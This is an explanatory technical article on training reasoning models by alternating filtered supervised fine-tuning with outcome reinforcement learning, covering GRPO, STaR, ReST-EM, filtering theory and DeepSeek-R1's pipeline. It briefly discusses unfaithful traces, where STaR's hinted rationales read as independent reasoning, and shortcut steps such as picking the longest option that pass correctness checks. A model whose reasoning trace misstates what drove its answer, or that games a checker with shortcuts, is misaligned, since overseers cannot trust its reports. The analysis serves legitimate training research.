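# Alternating supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered reasoning with outcome-based reinforcement learning

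## How the alternation works, and two readings of what it does

Alternating supervised fine-tuning with outcome-based reinforcement learning is a way to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out their working at length before they answer. A developer first uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for correct answers. The model then writes many solutions, and the developer filters them and trains a model to imitate those that remain. Reinforcement learning then resumes. The best-known model trained this way is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers have since used versions of the method to train search agents and models that plan for robots.

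A model's trace, or chain of thought, is the written reasoning that a person can read. A reward for correct answers does nothing to keep it readable. A model that reasons in a jumble of two languages still gets the full reward if its answer is right. A supervised round between two stretches of reinforcement learning gives developers a chance to correct this, because they choose the examples. It is less clear whether the round corrects the problem or mainly copies into the next model whatever the reward had already produced.

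### The loop

Everything starts from a base model, a network that has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has had no further training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of learning on a small set of chosen examples. Given a problem x and an example response y, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where π is the probability the model gives to each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The sum weights all tokens equally, so SFT copies a decisive step and a verbal tic with the same force.

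Most pipelines open with a cold start, a small supervised stage on long reasoning examples. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a vision-language model for robots and navigation, the developers used a few tens of thousands of traces, mainly to teach the format of thinking rather than its content. Outcome reinforcement learning (outcome RL) follows. The model attempts problems, and a checker compares each final answer with a reference or runs the submitted code against tests, without grading the reasoning steps. Training then makes successful responses more likely. The model saved at the end of this stage is the RL checkpoint.

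The next step is rejection sampling, in which the RL checkpoint generates several responses to each problem and the developers keep only those that pass a filter. SFT on these responses is one filtered supervised round, and the next RL stage starts from the resulting model.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* sampled four reasoning traces per problem. If each trace had a 10% chance of passing the filter, only about a third of the problems would yield any training examples (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34). Real pass rates vary by problem, so without rebalancing, easy problems dominate the training set and hard ones drop out.

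### GRPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm

Many of these pipelines use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of G responses to one problem, often 16, and each gets a reward r, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then scores each response against its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

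where r̄ is the mean reward in the group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. A group whose responses are all correct or all wrong provides no training signal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than its predecessors because it scores each response relative to the others in its group.

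The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network to estimate how well a half-written response will turn out. GRPO saves memory by using the group average as the baseline instead. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that such estimates are hard to make for long traces, since the model may later reverse what it wrote early on.

A applies equally to every token in the response, including those in the trace. Two correct responses in the same group get the same score even if the reasoning in one is muddled. GRPO includes a penalty for straying from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced that reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without limiting the total change. A developer who wants style to count during RL has to include it in the reward. DeepSeek did this with a language consistency reward, a bonus equal to the share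 of a trace's words that are in the target language.

### Expert iteration, STaR and Llama 2

The loop is older than reasoning models. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration on the board game Hex. A slow "expert", a tree search running 10,000 simulations per move, chooses moves. A fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to predict those moves and then guides the next search. In a test of the imitation step by itself, the network played about level with the search it had copied, winning 87 of 162 games against it. But when the same network guided the search, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games.

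*STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), extended the method to written reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues named expert iteration as an inspiration, but used a check against the known answer as the expert. They showed GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write a rationale and an answer for each training problem. They kept the rationales that led to correct answers, fine-tuned on them, and repeated until performance levelled off. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the resulting model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that others had fine-tuned to answer directly. STaR had no separate RL stage, and "expert iteration" now commonly means this loop of filtering and fine-tuning when people apply it to language models. It is still close to RL, because, as Zelikman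 and colleagues point out, discarding wrong samples acts as a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

STaR's loop stalls because problems the model fails supply no training examples. The team therefore gave the model the correct answer as a hint, collected the reasoning trace it then wrote, and deleted the hint from the training example. The trace reads as if the model had reasoned its way to the answer, but it scores badly on faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reports what determined the model's answer. Checking the final answer cannot detect this problem.

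Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) combined filtered fine-tuning with RL. For each prompt, Meta sampled several responses and kept the one scored highest by a reward model, a network trained on human preferences. Until the fourth version of the chat model, Meta used only this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. From then on, it ran PPO on the fine-tuned checkpoint before sampling again. This is the same basic alternation, except that the reward was for responses people preferred and not for a checked result. Meta also found that a skill could decline over repeated rounds. The third version, fine-tuned only on samples from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems, so Meta added the best samples from all earlier versions back into the training data.

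### What varies between pipelines

The choice of starting weights probably matters most. Zelikman and colleagues went back to the original pretrained model each round to avoid overfitting. *EvolveSearch* (2025), a method for training search agents, likewise fine-tunes a fixed base model every time, on a growing pool of responses from the RL stages. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* also restarts from its pretraining checkpoint, and argues that further tuning of the RL model would carry over the narrow range of outputs it had ended with. When a pipeline restarts like this, the RL checkpoint passes on only its text, so the next model can copy only the habits that show in that text.

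The alternative is to keep training the RL checkpoint itself, so that its habits stay in the weights until later training removes them. Clear examples are hard to find. *Search-E1* (2026) alternates GRPO with self-distillation from the model's own successful runs, and appears to continue directly from the RL model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also classifies DeepSeek-R1 this way, but according to DeepSeek's own training notes, both supervised stages start from the base model.

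Filters differ just as much. The minimum is a check that the answer is correct, and any further test reflects a preference about the reasoning. DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages, which is a test of form. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, a second language model scored each trace for coherence, repetition and whether its steps were based on the image, and the developers favoured problems on which the surviving traces agreed, to guard against lucky guesses. That filter examines more of the content, but it is only as good as the model doing the scoring. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) filters for length, using rejection sampling before RL to shift the model toward short traces.

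Some developers edit traces as well as selecting them. *Correct, Concise and Complete* describes reformatting model-written traces before training on them, and DeepSeek had people and a second model rewrite its cold-start examples. Editing can introduce a style that the RL checkpoint never produced, which filtering can't do because it only selects from traces the checkpoint already writes. If traces become more readable after a round that included rewriting, some of the improvement is due to the editing.

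The *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* round combined about a million filtered traces with examples that give an answer and no reasoning, to keep the model decisive on simple questions. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, justifies mixing data by its effect on two measures: pass@1, the average share of single attempts that succeed, and pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. It reports that filtered samples from the model help close the gap between the two, while fresh trajectories from outside the filtered set raise pass@N. On this account, training a model on its own successes makes it more reliable at things it could already sometimes do, but new abilities have to come from elsewhere.

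The number of rounds varies. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses one, which its developers found sufficient. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a general-purpose model with a strong emphasis on agent tasks, runs RL until it plateaus or reaches a set number of steps, replaces the cold-start data with the RL model's responses, fine-tunes, and resumes RL on harder problems. *Search-E1* also changes the problems between rounds. Any question solved at least once can supply training examples, but a question solved in every sampled attempt drops out of the next RL stage. Each additional round applies the filter again, but also gives whatever the filter misses another chance to become entrenched.

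### Two readings

Developers give different reasons for the supervised round. *GLM-4.5* cites efficiency, because RL on agent tasks is slow and self-distillation gives the next RL stage a better starting point. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* also cites efficiency, but adds that raw RL trajectories mix correct and spurious reasoning and need filtering before they are used for training.

The re-anchoring reading, which builds on the complaint about quality, is that RL lets reasoning drift and each supervised round pulls it back toward readable, endorsed forms. A trace is readable if a person can follow it easily, which is helped by a single language, ordinary words and a clear layout. Endorsement is more demanding because the developers would have to approve of the reasoning steps themselves. For example, a trace in tidy English that picks an option because it is the longest is readable, but the developers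 would not approve of that step.

If this reading is right, readability should rise at each supervised round. The rise should depend on the filter, and be small when the filter checks only for correct answers. The gain should also persist through the next RL stage. If RL undoes it within a few hundred steps, the supervised round did not act as an anchor.

The distillation reading is that the fine-tuning round mainly transfers to the next model what the previous one learned through outcome RL, much as the Hex apprentice learned to imitate the moves found by search. If so, accuracy should carry over even when the next model restarts from base weights, and style should change little unless the filter tests for it. Traits the filter does not test for, such as a tendency to pad or a shortcut that happens to give right answers, should carry over along with the useful skills.

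Some evidence will fit both readings. Carried-over accuracy does little to distinguish them, because re-anchoring gives no reason to expect the skill to vanish. Restarting from the base model also makes the style test harder to interpret, because base models are trained on a great deal of ordinary prose, and a short round of SFT may leave some of that style in place even when the filter ignores style. Whether the style survives the next RL stage is equally hard to interpret if that stage includes a language consistency reward, since the reward alone could preserve it.

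Both readings can be true at once. A supervised round that filters for correct answers and a single language can reduce language mixing while copying everything else in the reasoning, including faulty steps. It therefore makes more sense to ask about one trait at a time. The cleanest test would run two supervised rounds from the same RL checkpoint, one with a style filter and one without, using the same problems and equal amounts of data. RL would then resume from both models with no reward for style, and any difference in readability that remained at the end would be due to the filter.

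## What theory says a filtered supervised round can change

Some effects of a supervised round follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose the RL checkpoint generates a very large number of responses to each problem, the filter accepts or rejects each one, and SFT continues until the model produces the accepted responses in exactly the proportions in which they occur in the filtered data. Real rounds use a handful of samples and stop early, but the ideal case is still useful because any change it rules out must come from something other than the filter, such as edited traces or the way a model generalises to new problems.

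### The old policy, conditioned on acceptance

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the RL checkpoint writes response y, trace and answer together, when it is given problem x. Researchers call this set of probabilities the model's policy. Let f(x, y) be 1 if the filter accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The accepted responses then occur in the proportions

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, f(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, f(x,y)$$

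where Z(x) is the acceptance rate on problem x. If the filter checks only the answer, Z is the pass rate. The SFT loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in its training data, so q is the new policy. It is the old policy conditioned on acceptance. Rejected responses drop to zero, and every accepted response becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/Z.

If the checkpoint wrote one accepted solution three times as often as another, the new model will too, even if the rarer solution is much clearer. For any trait of the traces, such as padding or language mixing, the formula gives

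$$\text{share after} = \text{share before} \times \frac{\text{acceptance rate of traces with the trait}}{\text{overall acceptance rate}}$$

If a trait is unrelated to whether a trace is accepted, filtering doesn't change how common it is, as the distillation reading predicts. Re-anchoring therefore works only if the filter accepts readable traces at a higher rate than others. That might happen because the filter tests for readability or because readable traces are correct more often.

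The conditioned policy is also the smallest change that satisfies the filter. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove this using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(q‖p), a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is the average of log(q/p) over responses drawn from q, and it is zero only when the two are identical. For any policy q′ that writes nothing but accepted responses,

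$$D(q' \,\|\, p) = D(q' \,\|\, q) - \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every such q′, and the first is zero only when q′ equals q. The round therefore moves the model by −log Z, the smallest distance to any policy that always passes. That distance is 0.69 at an acceptance rate of 50% and 2.3 at 10%, so a stricter filter moves the model further.

### The first gradient step

Fine-tuning gets from p to q in many small steps. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out the direction of the first one. Let S be the set of accepted responses to x, and let θ be the model's weights. The gradient, which is the direction in weight space that raises a quantity fastest, of the log acceptance rate is

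$$\nabla_\theta \log Z = \frac{\sum_{y \in S} \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x)}{Z} = \frac{\sum_{y \in S} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{Z} = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \;\big|\; y \in S\big]$$

The middle step uses the identity that the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p. The final expression is the ordinary SFT step, averaged over accepted samples. So a model's first step of fine-tuning on its own correct responses is a reinforcement learning step on the log of its pass rate.

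Rejected samples don't appear in the supervised loss, so they lose probability only because probabilities must sum to one. GRPO lowers the probability of wrong responses directly by giving them negative scores.

Maximising the logarithm of the pass rate gives harder problems more weight. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes standard RL, which maximises the average pass rate, from maximum likelihood, which maximises the average of its logarithm. If Z is the pass rate, the slope of log Z is 1/Z, so a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets fifty times the weight of one it solves half the time. According to Davis and Recht's analysis, GRPO comes close to maximising the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate, which would make that ratio about five.

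Sampling weakens this emphasis on hard problems. With four samples, a problem with a 1% pass rate yields no correct response 96% of the time, and the developer has to skip it. This lowers its expected weight from 100 to about 4. The emphasis also depends on each problem counting equally in the training set, however many of its responses pass the filter. If the developer keeps every accepted response, easy problems supply more of them, the factor 1/Z cancels, and the first step follows the gradient of the plain pass rate.

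Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm. With a flexible enough model, all these objectives reach their maximum when every response is correct. A model that solves every problem reaches that maximum whether it writes in clear English or a jumble of languages. A correctness objective therefore doesn't determine readability, which depends on where the model started and how training proceeded.

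The identity is exact only for the first step, because afterwards the model changes while the dataset stays the same. For the rest of the round, Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected reward as an average over the old samples, each weighted by the ratio u of its new probability to its old one. They then apply u ≥ 1 + log u. The resulting lower bound on the RL objective is, apart from a constant, the SFT objective on accepted samples, so SFT raises that bound.

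At the start, u is 1 and the bound is exact. The bound loosens as the model moves away from the policy that generated the data. For example, if the acceptance rate was 10% and the model reaches the ideal result, its true pass rate on the training problems is 100%, but the bound guarantees only 33% (0.1 × (1 + ln 10)). Qin and Springenberg reweight the examples during training to tighten the bound.

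Dropping the rejected samples also limits how far one batch can move the model before the developer has to sample again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) points out that without negative examples, SFT has a bounded objective, which makes it stable, but that this objective also favors policies close to the one that produced the samples.

### Running the same filter twice

In the ideal case, a second round with the same problems and filter changes nothing. The model already writes only accepted responses after the first round, so Z is 1 and q equals the policy the second round started with.

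Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, give a fuller account of repeated rounds. Their method, ReST-EM, is a form of expert iteration with a correctness filter. They derive it from expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. They treat success as an event O and bound its log probability from below:

$$\log P(O{=}1 \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\big[\log P(O{=}1 \mid x,y)\big] - D(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

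The first step holds the model fixed and chooses the q that maximizes the bound. This q is proportional to reward times p, which for a reward of 0 or 1 is the conditioned policy. The second step holds q fixed and fits the model to it, which is SFT. Neither step can lower the bound, and after the first step the bound equals the log pass rate. With exact fitting, the pass rate on the training problems therefore cannot fall from one round to the next.

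ReST, an earlier method, fine-tuned several times on each batch of samples and raised the reward threshold each time. Singh and colleagues note that raising the threshold has no effect when rewards are only 0 or 1, because every threshold in between accepts the same responses.

The gains from later rounds must then come from effects the formula leaves out. After training on some problems, the model may solve others that had supplied no examples, and the next round can train on those solutions. What the model learns may also carry over to problems outside the training set. And since real fine-tuning stops short of the ideal, a second round can bring the model closer to it. These effects are large enough to matter in practice. On competition mathematics, three rounds of ReST-EM beat a single round with three times as many samples.

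Filtering for correctness in one round and readability in the next gives the same result as applying both filters at once, provided nothing else changes in between. A developer can therefore add a readability filter late, as long as the model still writes some readable traces. If RL has made those traces extremely rare, the filter has almost nothing to select.

Shenfeld and colleagues extend the argument to outcome RL. They treat each update in a policy gradient method, such as GRPO or PPO, as conditioning the current policy on success and then fitting the model to the result. Under their assumptions, RL converges on the fully successful policy closest to its starting point. A supervised round after such a run, on the same problems and with the same correctness check, would have no errors left to correct and could only copy the policy RL had reached. This is the best theoretical case for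 the distillation reading, but it depends on idealised conditions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires a geometric property that neural networks do not generally have. Developers also usually stop RL well before it solves every problem.

### A worked example

Suppose an RL checkpoint's traces are either readable or mixed-language, and either right or wrong, which gives four types. Readable traces make up 40% of the total, and 60% of them are right. The other 60% mix languages, and 80% of those are right.

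| Type of trace | RL checkpoint | After a correctness filter | After correctness and readability filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, correct | 24% | 33% | 100% |
| Readable, wrong | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Mixed-language, correct | 48% | 67% | 0% |
| Mixed-language, wrong | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| All readable traces | 40% | 33% | 100% |

The correctness filter accepts 72% of the traces, and a third of those (24/72) are readable. A supervised round with this filter makes the model's traces less readable, even though every training example is correct, because mixed traces pass the filter more often than readable ones.

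Adding a readability filter raises the readable share to 100%, but it discards two thirds of the correct traces (48/72) and accepts only 24% of all traces. By the KL measure, the round then moves the model by 1.43 instead of 0.33. If the developer samples four traces per problem and every problem has this mix, about a third of the problems supply no training example, compared with fewer than 1% under the correctness filter alone. Real problems differ in their mix, and those that only mixed-language traces solve would disappear from the training set.

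The round doesn't change the relative proportions of the traces that pass the filter. Suppose a quarter of the readable, correct traces reach the answer by a shortcut the developers would reject, such as picking the longest option. After the round, all of the new model's traces are readable, but these shortcut traces have risen from 6% of the checkpoint's traces to 25% of the new model's, because the filter discarded so many others.

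### The next reinforcement learning stage

Suppose fine-tuning falls slightly short of the ideal, so that 95% of the model's traces are readable and 5% are mixed. RL resumes on new problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Readable traces are still right 60% of the time and mixed ones 80%, so the average reward is 0.61. Readable traces average 0.01 below that and mixed ones 0.19 above, so RL again favours the mixed form.

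The shift may be slow at first. A group of 16 responses has a 44% chance of containing no mixed traces, in which case it provides no comparison between the two forms. If each training pass acted like conditioning on correctness, it would multiply the odds of a mixed trace by 4/3 (80/60), and mixed traces would outnumber readable ones after eleven passes.

This calculation assumes that the model can change how often it uses each form but not how accurate each form is. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) analyses outcome RL similarly, as a choice among reasoning patterns with different success rates. In its theory, RL shifts probability toward the most successful pattern, but much more slowly when another pattern is nearly as good.

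Under that assumption, repeating a correctness filter keeps changing the model. The filter always has wrong answers to remove, and each pass moves the model further toward the mixed form. The earlier result that a second pass adds nothing holds only if the model can become perfectly accurate on the training problems.

If the model can do that, RL has much less effect on readability. Conditioning the 95% readable model on correctness leaves it 93% readable (0.57/0.61), and readability then stops falling because every response is correct. Actual training presumably falls between these extremes. How quickly readability erodes depends largely on whether the model can learn to be as accurate in readable traces as in mixed ones.

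A developer can also change the reward by adding a bonus b for readable traces. If every readable trace gets the bonus, right or wrong, readable traces average 0.6 + b against 0.8 for mixed ones, so b must exceed 0.2 to reverse the preference. If only correct readable traces get it, they average 0.6 × (1 + b), so b must exceed one third. Either way, as long as the two accuracies stay fixed, the developer gives up some accuracy, since a model that always wrote readable traces would be right 60% of the time and one that always mixed languages would be right 80% of the time.

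DeepSeek's language consistency reward is the share of a trace's words that are in the target language, so a mixed trace still receives part of it. Suppose a developer adds this reward at full weight to an outcome reward that averages 0.8 for mixed traces and 0.6 for fully readable ones. If a mixed trace has 90% of its words in the target language, its total reward averages 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, compared with 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 for a fully readable trace. Training would still favour the mixed trace. The language reward is therefore more effective against heavy mixing than against a few foreign words.

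All of this depends on the difference in accuracy between readable and mixed traces. If they were equally accurate, a correctness filter would leave the readable share at 40%, and the next RL stage would not systematically raise or lower it. Any readability added by a supervised round would last, apart from random drift, and even a tiny bonus for readability would increase it further. If readable traces were more accurate, rewarding correct answers would be enough to increase their share.

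### Restarting from the base model

The formula for q has no term for the model being trained. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a base model and the RL checkpoint would end the round with the same policy on the training problems, so restarting from the base model would not make the reasoning any more readable. In the worked example, a base model that never mixed languages would still learn to mix them two thirds of the time if the filter checked only for correctness.

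The starting weights affect any behavior that the training data do not determine. Restarting from the base model can remove habits that the filter never tested for, because only the checkpoint's accepted text is passed on. Suppose the checkpoint repeats itself when it is stuck, but only in attempts that fail. The filter removes every example of this habit, so the base model does not learn it from the data. If training continues from the checkpoint instead, the habit may remain in the weights and reappear on a new problem.

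Restarting from the base model can also make the reasoning more readable when the filter ignores style, because the fine-tuned model copies its training data incompletely and keeps some of the base model's ordinary prose. This gain would have the effect of re-anchoring, but the filter would not have caused it, and longer fine-tuning could reduce it.

Singh and colleagues restarted from the base model each round to limit drift and overfitting. They compared this with continuing from the previous round's model by training a version of Google's PaLM 2 on introductory programming problems. The two methods did about equally well on those problems, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training set. This fits the idea that restarting removes side effects of earlier training. However, their method, ReST-EM, has no separate RL stage, and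 the comparison measured accuracy, not the style of the reasoning.

A restart also breaks the gradient identity, because the samples no longer come from the model being trained. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes SFT in this case as reinforcement learning with an implied reward of one divided by the probability the model currently gives the response. Rarer responses therefore get larger rewards, and the variance has no upper limit as the probability approaches zero. Long traces from an RL checkpoint may be very unlikely under the base model, so the early training steps can change the base model much more than they would change the checkpoint.

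Qin and Springenberg avoid this problem by starting training from the policy that produced the data. If that policy is unavailable, they first train a model to imitate all the samples, including the rejected ones. A pipeline that fine-tunes the base model only on accepted traces skips that step, so the bound is loose from the start.

Research on forgetting suggests that switching to a filtered supervised round may still do little damage to a model's older abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. GRPO preserved older abilities much better than SFT on examples from outside sources (DeepSeek-R1, for the mathematics task). The team then tested whether this advantage came from penalising wrong answers or from using on-policy data, meaning samples from the model's current policy.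 On the science questions, training on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, behaved much like GRPO, so the source of the samples mattered more than the penalty.

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on responses from an RL-trained one, and the fine-tuned model matched RL's trade-off between accuracy on the new task and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds that SFT on traces produced during RL, or on data regenerated every epoch, can substantially reduce forgetting, but that sampling once from the initial policy is not enough. Both results support the distillation reading that much of what RL achieves, including its limited forgetting, can pass to another model through text.

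*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) disputes how much the source of the samples matters. It separately varies the source, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The learning rate determined how much the models forgot, and the source of the samples did not necessarily play a central role. Minimising the divergence from the training data to the model, as SFT does, worked well whichever model wrote the samples. This suggests that a restarted base model may learn well from a later version of itself, although the experiments tested a weaker model learning from a stronger one. On-policy data helped models solve harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle, but the advantage did not reliably last through a later stage of outcome RL.

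## DeepSeek-R1: how its supervised rounds were built and what each stage changed

DeepSeek released the preprint *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in Nature that September. Its supplement contains most of the detail about the supervised data. The pipeline produced five models, all derived from DeepSeek-V3-Base.

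| Model | Starting weights | Training that produced it |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Base model | Outcome RL only |
| Dev1 | Base model | SFT on thousands of rewritten R1-Zero traces (the cold start) |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Outcome RL with a language consistency reward |
| Dev3 | Base model | SFT on 804,745 examples, roughly three quarters of them filtered Dev2 responses |
| R1 | Dev3 | RL for correct answers, consistent language, helpfulness and harmlessness |

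The pipeline fine-tunes the base model twice on reasoning text from an earlier model. Text from R1-Zero is used to produce Dev1, and text from Dev2 is used to produce Dev3. The first round, the cold start, prepares the model for RL. It is also a round of supervised fine-tuning on filtered reasoning from an RL checkpoint, R1-Zero, though that reasoning was heavily edited.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without supervised examples because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model could discover. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required tags.

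Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and words associated with checking, such as "mistake" and "verify", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on and became common only after step 8,000.

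The traces were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing comes from the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages. After the trace, a reasoning model writes a summary for the user, but R1-Zero's summaries gave only the final result.

### The cold start

To build the cold-start data, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write several responses to each of thousands of problems and kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. Software compared mathematical answers with the reference, and simple rules caught repetition and mixed languages. The programming problems came from two competition sites, Codeforces (5,151) and AtCoder (2,504). Neither site's original tests were public, so DeepSeek had an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write candidate tests. It discarded tests that rejected correct submissions, then selected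 tests that exposed faulty submissions.

To rewrite the surviving traces, DeepSeek first had human annotators put some of them into a more natural, conversational style. It then gave these to a language model as examples, had it rewrite more traces in the same way, and had people check the results. DeepSeek also used DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, to polish the reasoning and translate it into the language of the question. V3 wrote the new summaries from the traces and was instructed not to add reasoning steps or conclusions of its own. DeepSeek did not publish a matching prompt for rewriting the traces, so it is unclear how closely the edited reasoning follows what R1-Zero wrote.

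DeepSeek wanted traces that start by understanding the problem, then reason in detail with some reflection and checking, all in the first person. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". The supplement calls the motive "primarily product-driven", because users find reasoning more intuitive and engaging when it reads like a person thinking. It also warns that this style may elicit "unwarranted trust", and attributes the vivid reasoning mainly to DeepSeek's engineering rather than to any human-like intelligence in the model.

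The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave more technical reasons for the cold start, which was meant to prevent instability early in RL, make responses readable and improve performance. It included no warning about trust. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek reduced the anthropomorphic language after comments from reviewers, and the warning may have been added in that revision.

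R1's best-known habit, stopping to check its work in a first-person voice, therefore has two origins. The checking emerged in R1-Zero through RL, and most of the first-person voice came from the rewrite. This is re-anchoring in the sense that DeepSeek deliberately moved the traces toward a form people like to read, though it edited the traces as well as filtering them. Because the rewrite also concerned how the reasoning sounds, a faulty step in a trace with a correct answer could survive it and become more persuasive. DeepSeek had some reservations about the change, noting that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond what human habits of thought allow.

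The cold start also transferred a good deal of skill. Dev1 scored 59.0% on AIME after training on only thousands of examples. That is 43.4 points above R1-Zero's starting score of 15.6%, or about 70% of the improvement R1-Zero made over its whole RL run. Imitating DeepSeek-V3, which had polished the traces, would not explain this gain, since V3 scores only 39.2%.

Some of this ability may have been in the base model already. DeepSeek says the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. A few thousand examples may have been enough to get the base model to reason at length, whatever they contained. Fine-tuning the base model on long traces from another source would have shown how much R1-Zero's own reasoning contributed, but DeepSeek did not do this.

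### The first reinforcement learning stage

DeepSeek then produced Dev2 by running outcome RL on Dev1, with the same learning rate and group size as for R1-Zero. The problems came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. The main addition was the language consistency reward, which DeepSeek summed directly with the other rewards and kept even though it had slightly reduced coding performance in an ablation on a smaller model. According to the first preprint, this stage continued until the model had nearly stopped improving.

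Dev2 had been trained on edited, single-language traces and rewarded for staying in one language, but DeepSeek still describes its output as "sometimes chaotic and difficult to read" and gives this as the reason for filtering it in the next stage. This is the closest thing to direct published evidence of the drift that the re-anchoring reading assumes. The evidence is weak, because DeepSeek does not say how often the problem occurred or whether Dev1 had been any better.

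### The second supervised round

For the second round, DeepSeek sampled several responses per problem from Dev2 and kept only the correct ones. It also removed traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek did not publish how many responses it sampled per problem, its cutoff for long paragraphs, or the share of correct traces that failed these readability tests. The last figure matters most because the filter could have changed the model's style a great deal if half of the correct traces failed, but hardly at all if only 2% did.

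The problems were also more varied than in the first RL stage, which had used only problems whose answers fixed rules could check. For some of the new problems, DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer and the model's response and had it judge whether the response was correct. The example prompt defines a correct answer as one that agrees with the reference in both reasoning and conclusion, which comes close to a test for endorsed reasoning. But V3 could test the reasoning only where the reference included some, and only if it saw the model's trace as well as the summary, and DeepSeek doesn't specify whether either condition was met.

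DeepSeek describes no rewriting of the reasoning traces at this stage. In a published sample on a mathematics problem, the trace opens in a chatty first person and later lists its steps to check them. In another, on writing a small Python class, the model works through the code in ordinary sentences and unformatted lines, and formatted code blocks appear only in the summary. If these samples are typical, Dev2 kept the conversational style of the cold start through a full stage of RL, although language was the only part of that style the reward covered. DeepSeek may have chosen tidy examples.

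The other roughly 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek reused parts of the supervised data for DeepSeek-V3 and added software engineering tasks such as program repair and web development. It had V3 write a trace before answering some of these prompts, but not simple ones such as "hello." The traces were supposed to use short paragraphs, a conversational tone and no technical formatting, and to begin by considering who the user was and what they needed, including unstated needs. People then checked the outputs for accuracy.

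These traces came from a different model, not from an RL checkpoint in the pipeline, so neither filtering nor distillation of RL describes them well. DeepSeek used them to teach a preferred way of thinking directly. They make up a small part of the data, as the breakdown by subject shows.

| Subject | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
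| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
| Science | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1% |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6% |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 | 100% |

General tasks account for 22% of the examples but only 6% of the tokens, because their responses are short. Since the SFT loss is summed over tokens, most of the training signal came from long mathematical and programming traces. The first four subjects total about 627,000 examples, slightly more than the 600,000 DeepSeek reports for reasoning, probably because the code category includes some software engineering tasks.

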